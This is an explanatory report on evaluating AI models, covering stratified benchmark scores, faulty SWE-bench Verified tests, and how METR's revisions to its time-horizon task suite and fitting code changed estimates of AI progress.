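|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | 0.163 | 0.165 |
| High | Low | High | 0.197 | 0.199 |
| High | High | Low | 0.353 | 0.356 |
| High | Low | Low | 0.235 | 0.239 |
| Low | High | High | 0.349 | 0.180 |
| Low | Low | High | 0.207 | 0.154 |
| Low | High | Low | 0.628 | 0.600 |
| Low | Low | Low | 0.397 | 0.370 |

Chronos-2 is ahead on all four seasonal types, but never by more than 0.004. CrossFormer is ahead on the other four, and on one of them Chronos-2's error is nearly twice CrossFormer's. According to the paper's text, foundation models win six of the eight types. Chronos-2 wins only four in the table, so the claim may refer to averages over whole families of models.

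Balancing the types hardly affects which model ranks first in this case. With these errors, Chronos-2 would have the lower average only if seasonal series made up more than about 96% of the test. CrossFormer also comes first on the Timer datasets, and the two benchmarks' rankings have a correlation of 0.865. Separate results still help someone choose a model, because the two perform almost equally on strongly seasonal data but can differ greatly on data with a clear trend and no daily pattern.

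The ranking on a test that is balanced in one respect can still depend on its mix of items in another. Xue, Zhu and colleagues gave each model 96, 576 or 1,024 past readings, with equal weight for each length. With 96 readings, the models trained on the benchmark's data had an average error of 0.343, against 0.455 for the foundation models. The foundation models had lower errors with the longer histories, at 0.256 against 0.293 with 576 readings and 0.245 against 0.299 with 1,024. Averaged over all three lengths, the models trained on the benchmark's data came out slightly ahead, with an error of 0.312 against 0.319. If the shortest history had less than about 29% of the weight instead of a third, and the other two split the rest equally, the foundation models would have the lower average error.

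### A second score on cleaned coding tasks

Evaluators can also separate sound test items from faulty ones. In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark, and the same for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check.

The best evidence for separating the tasks comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), which looks for tests that require details the task never mentions. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task asks the agent to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the repaired code returns the exact string "0-0-0", which nobody reading the task could know.

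Two language models judged all 500 tasks from their descriptions and tests alone, and flagged 117. On tasks where earlier evidence had settled whether the tests were overspecified, the judges caught 89% of the overspecified tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The top 30 submissions solve an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others, so their overall score of about 75% combines two very different results. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) found a gap in the same direction for seven models on coding tasks in five programming languages.

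A low score on flagged tasks could mean that the tasks are hard rather than that the tests are unfair. To investigate, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the suspect requirements and then re-graded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, so part of the effect comes from making any test easier. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks counted, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu rightly call these gains an upper bound, because some of the patches may still be wrong.

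How much a cleaned subset changes the ranking depends on the rule for excluding tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* recomputed the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard under two rules. The top three entries kept their places under both. Warp, a coding agent originally in 11th place with 75.6%, fell to 15th with 79.7% when the researchers removed only tasks with major faults. When they also removed tasks with minor faults, it rose to fourth with 88.3%. A company that saw these figures before choosing a rule could pick the one that ranked its own product higher. Because the researchers worried about this, they published every finding and the rankings under both rules instead of offering an official cleaned leaderboard.

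The way auditors find faulty tasks can also inflate the second score. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found faults in 82 of them (59.4%). If a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks but none of those 82, removing them raises its score from 80% to 96%. The audit did not check the tasks that o3 solved reliably, where tests may be too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 incorrect patches that SWE-bench Verified's tests had accepted, and correcting the results changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard ranks.

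Auditors also disagree about which tasks are clean. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review judged 27.4% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% for overspecified tests alone. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66%, although more than half of their repairs only changed the grading set-up. Two "clean" scores based on different audits could therefore cover quite different tasks, so Ganhotra's proposal works only if the leaderboard publishes the list of tasks it counts as clean.

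The faulty tasks should also be scored separately. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that it remembered from the software's release notes but that the task description did not explicitly require. If a new model improves mainly on tasks whose tests require unstated details, it has probably memorised more of the answers.

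### Small strata and convenient ones

Dividing a test makes each result less precise. If a 500-item test is split into eight equal strata, each has about 62 items and a confidence interval nearly three times as wide. On the 51-task Hard split, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 58.8% has a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 71%. Large gaps are still visible at this size. Gemini and GPT-6 Astra are practically tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. The four systems with the best overall scores range from 88% to 98% on the Hard split, and Dan and colleagues say the split can't distinguish between them.

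Choosing strata by looking at the results is a worse problem. Suppose two equally good models each fail a random 10% of 1,000 tasks, and someone defines the "hard" tasks as the 100 that the first model failed. On those tasks the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%. Dan and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing only tasks that at least two of five model families failed, and they edited 39 of the 51 task descriptions afterwards. The split may still be somewhat unfair to the models whose failures helped define it.

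When two models have attempted different items, someone could choose strata that reverse the overall result. *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How To Win Without Overtly Cheating)* (2008) works out when this is possible. Suppose model A solves 60 of its 100 items and model B solves 50 of a different 100. Someone could label the items so that A solves 56 of 80 "easy" items and 4 of 20 "hard" ones, while B solves 16 of 20 easy items and 34 of 80 hard ones. B then leads by 80% to 70% on the easy items and by 42.5% to 20% on the hard ones.

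If both models attempt the same items, the model that trails overall can't lead in every stratum, but its supporters can still look for one where it does. Two equally good models would appear to differ significantly in about three of MMLU's subjects by chance. The best protection is to announce the strata and weights before testing and publish the results for every stratum.

### One number for readers who want one

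Most readers will still want a single score, and a leaderboard can give them one if it states the mix of item types and keeps it fixed. QuitoBench reports one average that counts every series equally and another that counts every type equally. Neither matches any particular company's data, but a company that knows its own mix can use it to weight the published errors for each type. Similarly, a software team whose work resembles the Hard split would probably do better with Claude Sonnet 5 than with Gemini 3.8 Flash, even though Gemini ranks one place higher.

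## How can a benchmark be revised without distorting the trend it measures?

Benchmark owners eventually have to repair or replace items because people find faults in the questions or the grading, answers leak into training data, or the test becomes too easy. If the best model already solves 97% of the items, the next one can gain at most 3 points, however much better it is, and some of the remaining items may be impossible because they are faulty. Once the items change, new models take a different test from the one older models took.

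A reader who only wants to choose between two current models can ignore the old version of a benchmark, but measuring how fast AI has improved since 2023 requires scores for models from several years. A revision that lowers the scores of older models and raises those of newer ones makes progress look faster, even if no model has changed.

### New tasks for METR's time horizon

This happened in January 2026 to one of the best-known trends in AI, the growth in time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure with a set of mostly software tasks. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since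 2019.

The January revision, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. That left 102 tasks unchanged, less than half of the new suite. METR also replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source package.

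The main benefit was more precise estimates for strong models. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks and estimated the human time for the rest.

These are the horizons in minutes for seven models that METR measured with both versions:

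| Model | Original version | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the first version of GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold by METR's old estimates and 91-fold by its new ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, which is roughly how much the doubling time shortened. The difference in yearly growth is larger, with horizons growing 4.6-fold a year under the old estimate and 6.9-fold under the new one. The two trends cover slightly different sets of models, so the revised tasks and software may not explain the whole difference.

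METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but adds that this is weak reassurance. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and two suites that share so many tasks should agree more closely than that.

Some readers took the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, said the most relevant news for people who follow AI was the faster estimates of progress, and put the current rate at about tenfold a year. The old version already gave about that rate for models since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days. The new version shortened the doubling time to 89 days, or about 17-fold a year.

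### Did the tasks or the software move the estimates?

Because METR changed the tasks and the software together, it needed bridging runs to separate their effects. It ran five models on the old tasks in both programs, and three of them on the new tasks in both programs as well. The horizons are again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
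|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

METR concluded that the new tasks and random variation accounted for most of the changes, and the software for a relatively small share. On the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly the same horizons. On the old tasks, changing the software raised some horizons and lowered others, and only three tasks had significantly different success rates. A paired comparison did find that GPT-4o and o3 succeeded significantly more often in Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold happened to work slightly better for those two models.

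This conclusion seems sound for the newer models, but for o3 the size of each effect depends on the order of the changes. If METR had replaced the software first, o3's result would have dropped from 94 minutes to 78 and then risen to 119 with the new tasks. If it had replaced the tasks first, the result would have risen to 116 and then gained another 3 minutes from the software. This dependence on order is the interaction term from the opening example, and it is the reason to run all four combinations of tasks and software.

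The case is weaker for older models. Changing only the software cut GPT-4o's horizon by 35%, and so did changing only the tasks. The two versions of GPT-4 with the largest falls were not among the five models. However, before a March 2023 version of GPT-4 became unavailable, METR measured it on the new tasks in Vivaria. If that is the version in the earlier table, as its name suggests, the switch to Inspect did not cause its 35% fall.

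METR explains that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite an improvement and accepts that the suite now measures a slightly different quantity.

Measuring ability in human task time may have added to the fall for GPT-4. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A small change in measured ability can therefore move a horizon of 5 or 10 minutes much further than it would move one of several hours. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

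### A fitting mistake that favoured the newest models

A time horizon is not a simple average of passes and failures. METR's Alexander Barry, in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, sets out the calculation. The probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, the software looks for the h and β that best match its results, which means the values with the highest total of

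Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the share of successful attempts on a task. The weight w is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the same family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as 4 unrelated tasks.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code multiplied this total by 10 and then subtracted β². Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a formula from fitting noise. Here it penalised steep slopes, so every fitted curve was a little too flat.

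For example, suppose a strong model completes 75% of four-hour tasks. The formula then gives a 50% horizon of h = 4 hours × 3^(1/β), which is 12 hours if the slope β is 1 and 15.8 hours if β is 0.8, because a flatter curve through the same point reaches 50% at a longer task length. Flattening the curve has the opposite effect for a weak model that completes 25% of four-minute tasks. Its curve is already below 50% at four minutes, so its horizon drops from 1.3 minutes to 1.0. The strong model's horizon would be 540 times the weak one's if β is 1 and about 935 times if β is 0.8.

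The real effect was much smaller but went in the same direction. Correcting the mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress. The January figures above predate the correction.

This revision was easier than January's because METR already had every model's results and only had to recalculate. It could therefore correct the whole series, including the results for models that their developers had since withdrawn.

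### Too few hard tasks left

The mistake mattered most for the strongest models because the suite had few tasks they couldn't do. It contained no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence of where a strong model's curve would fall to 50%. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

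Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was flat partly because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve was steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

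The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the tasks were public, and leaving them out usually moved a model's horizon by 5% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks on which it had done extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A future revision that dropped those five tasks would still make the model look much weaker.

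In May 2026 METR warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite. New models were approaching a limit of the test that only longer tasks could remove.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) supplied those tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR's report of 20 November. Time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, now double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

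That doubling time, about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR gave in January for models released since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it gave for models released since 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up or slowed down depending on which earlier figure a reader picks. A fair comparison must use the same starting year and the same tasks.

News coverage can confuse the versions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is close to the January figure for models since 2023. A reader who relied on this summary would think the trend had barely changed since METR first published it.

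Comparing the end points of the old and new horizons gives a check on whether the new tasks distorted the trend. Going from 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 takes about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. This roughly agrees with METR's figure, so the new tasks don't seem to have produced a large jump. But this check is weak because it uses only two points and because 27 hours is beyond what the old suite could measure reliably.

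The November update also includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. If METR included many tasks like these in the time horizon, the newest estimates could fall even though the models had not become worse. Keeping the checkable tasks separate avoids this problem, but the trend then covers only work that someone can check.

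For a fixed set of tasks, the trend seems less sensitive than the individual horizons to errors in the human times. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for such errors in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

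If METR had overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. This could happen if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. The choice of tasks is a separate problem, and in January it probably affected the doubling time more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did.

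### Renaming, replacing and retiring tests

Other organisations make the break more visible by renaming the revised benchmark. The refined 1,000-question edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many disciplines, is called HLE-Diamond. Readers are then less likely to treat scores from the two editions as one series, provided that people who quote the scores keep the suffix. The owners still have to run some models on both editions to show how the scores relate.

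When an index averages several tests, replacing one that has become too easy can lower a model's score even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model scores 90, 80 and 70 on three tests, for an average of 80. If the index's owner replaces the easiest test with a harder one on which the model scores 30, the average falls to 60. Artificial Analysis, the testing company, numbers the versions of its Intelligence Index and keeps a list of legacy tests alongside version 5. A version number helps keep readers from comparing the 80 with the 60 by mistake. A list of old tests lets them look up past results, but the old series continues only if someone runs new models on those tests.

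Retiring a benchmark is the cleanest way to end a trend, but it loses the most information. In 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the best coding models because of faulty tests and contamination. Passing its tests had also become a poor guide to useful work. In a March 2026 study summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the software projects would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written patches that passed the tests.

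OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July after auditing the tasks. A company that followed OpenAI's advice would have had to start a new record of coding progress and then abandon it within months. People were unlikely to mistake the change of test for a decline, because the tests had different names and scores on SWE-bench Pro were at first much lower. Small repairs to a benchmark that keeps its name are more likely to mislead people.

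### When the old models are gone

Bridging runs are the best way to connect two versions, but they require models that someone can still run. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January. Some of the other 19 were no longer available, and METR left out others because they had been far behind the leaders at release. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The missing models include the oldest ones, which matters because points at the ends of a trend have the most influence on its slope.

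To convert the missing scores, an evaluator needs a conversion that varies with ability, based on bridging models that cover the range where it will be used. The average change in the models that did run can be badly misleading. METR's seven published changes, averaged as ratios, give a fall of about 4%. Applying that to GPT-3.5 would leave its horizon almost unchanged, although the horizons of both versions of GPT-4, the nearest models in age and ability, fell by 35% or more.

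Publishing a separate table for each version avoids guesswork. METR's results page has one view per version and a dated list of changes, much like the separate tabs for τ²-bench. Rankings within each view are sound, at least as far as the tasks go. But the original view stops in November 2025, and version 1.1 has no new measurements of models from before 2023, so neither covers the whole period. A withdrawn model also stays in the old table, with no newer models to compare it with.

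A joined series covers the whole period by using old scores for models that lack new ones and new scores for the rest. When METR did this, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although the trend since 2023 became much steeper. The three oldest points were unchanged, the GPT-4 estimates in the middle fell and the latest estimates rose, so a straight line fitted slightly less well but had the same slope. If the new tasks had lowered the three oldest models' time horizons as they did GPT-4's, the long-term trend would have been steeper too. The unchanged doubling time is therefore poor evidence that the revision did not affect the long-term trend.

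Saved results can make up for some of the missing runs. When a revision keeps some items unchanged, evaluators can use them to score every model on those items alone, including models that no longer exist. METR has published its data for both versions, so outsiders could compare the two on the 102 unchanged tasks. But the shared tasks are useful only within their range of difficulty. Very weak models fail nearly all of the long tasks and very strong ones pass nearly all of the short ones, so evaluators can learn little from either group about how two suites of different difficulty relate.

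Evaluators can also run the bridge before a model is withdrawn. METR did this for o1-preview and the early version of GPT-4, testing them on the new tasks while the models were still available, though only in the old software. This takes planning, because METR needs about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model. An evaluator with a limited budget could start with models that are about to be withdrawn, because the others can be tested later.
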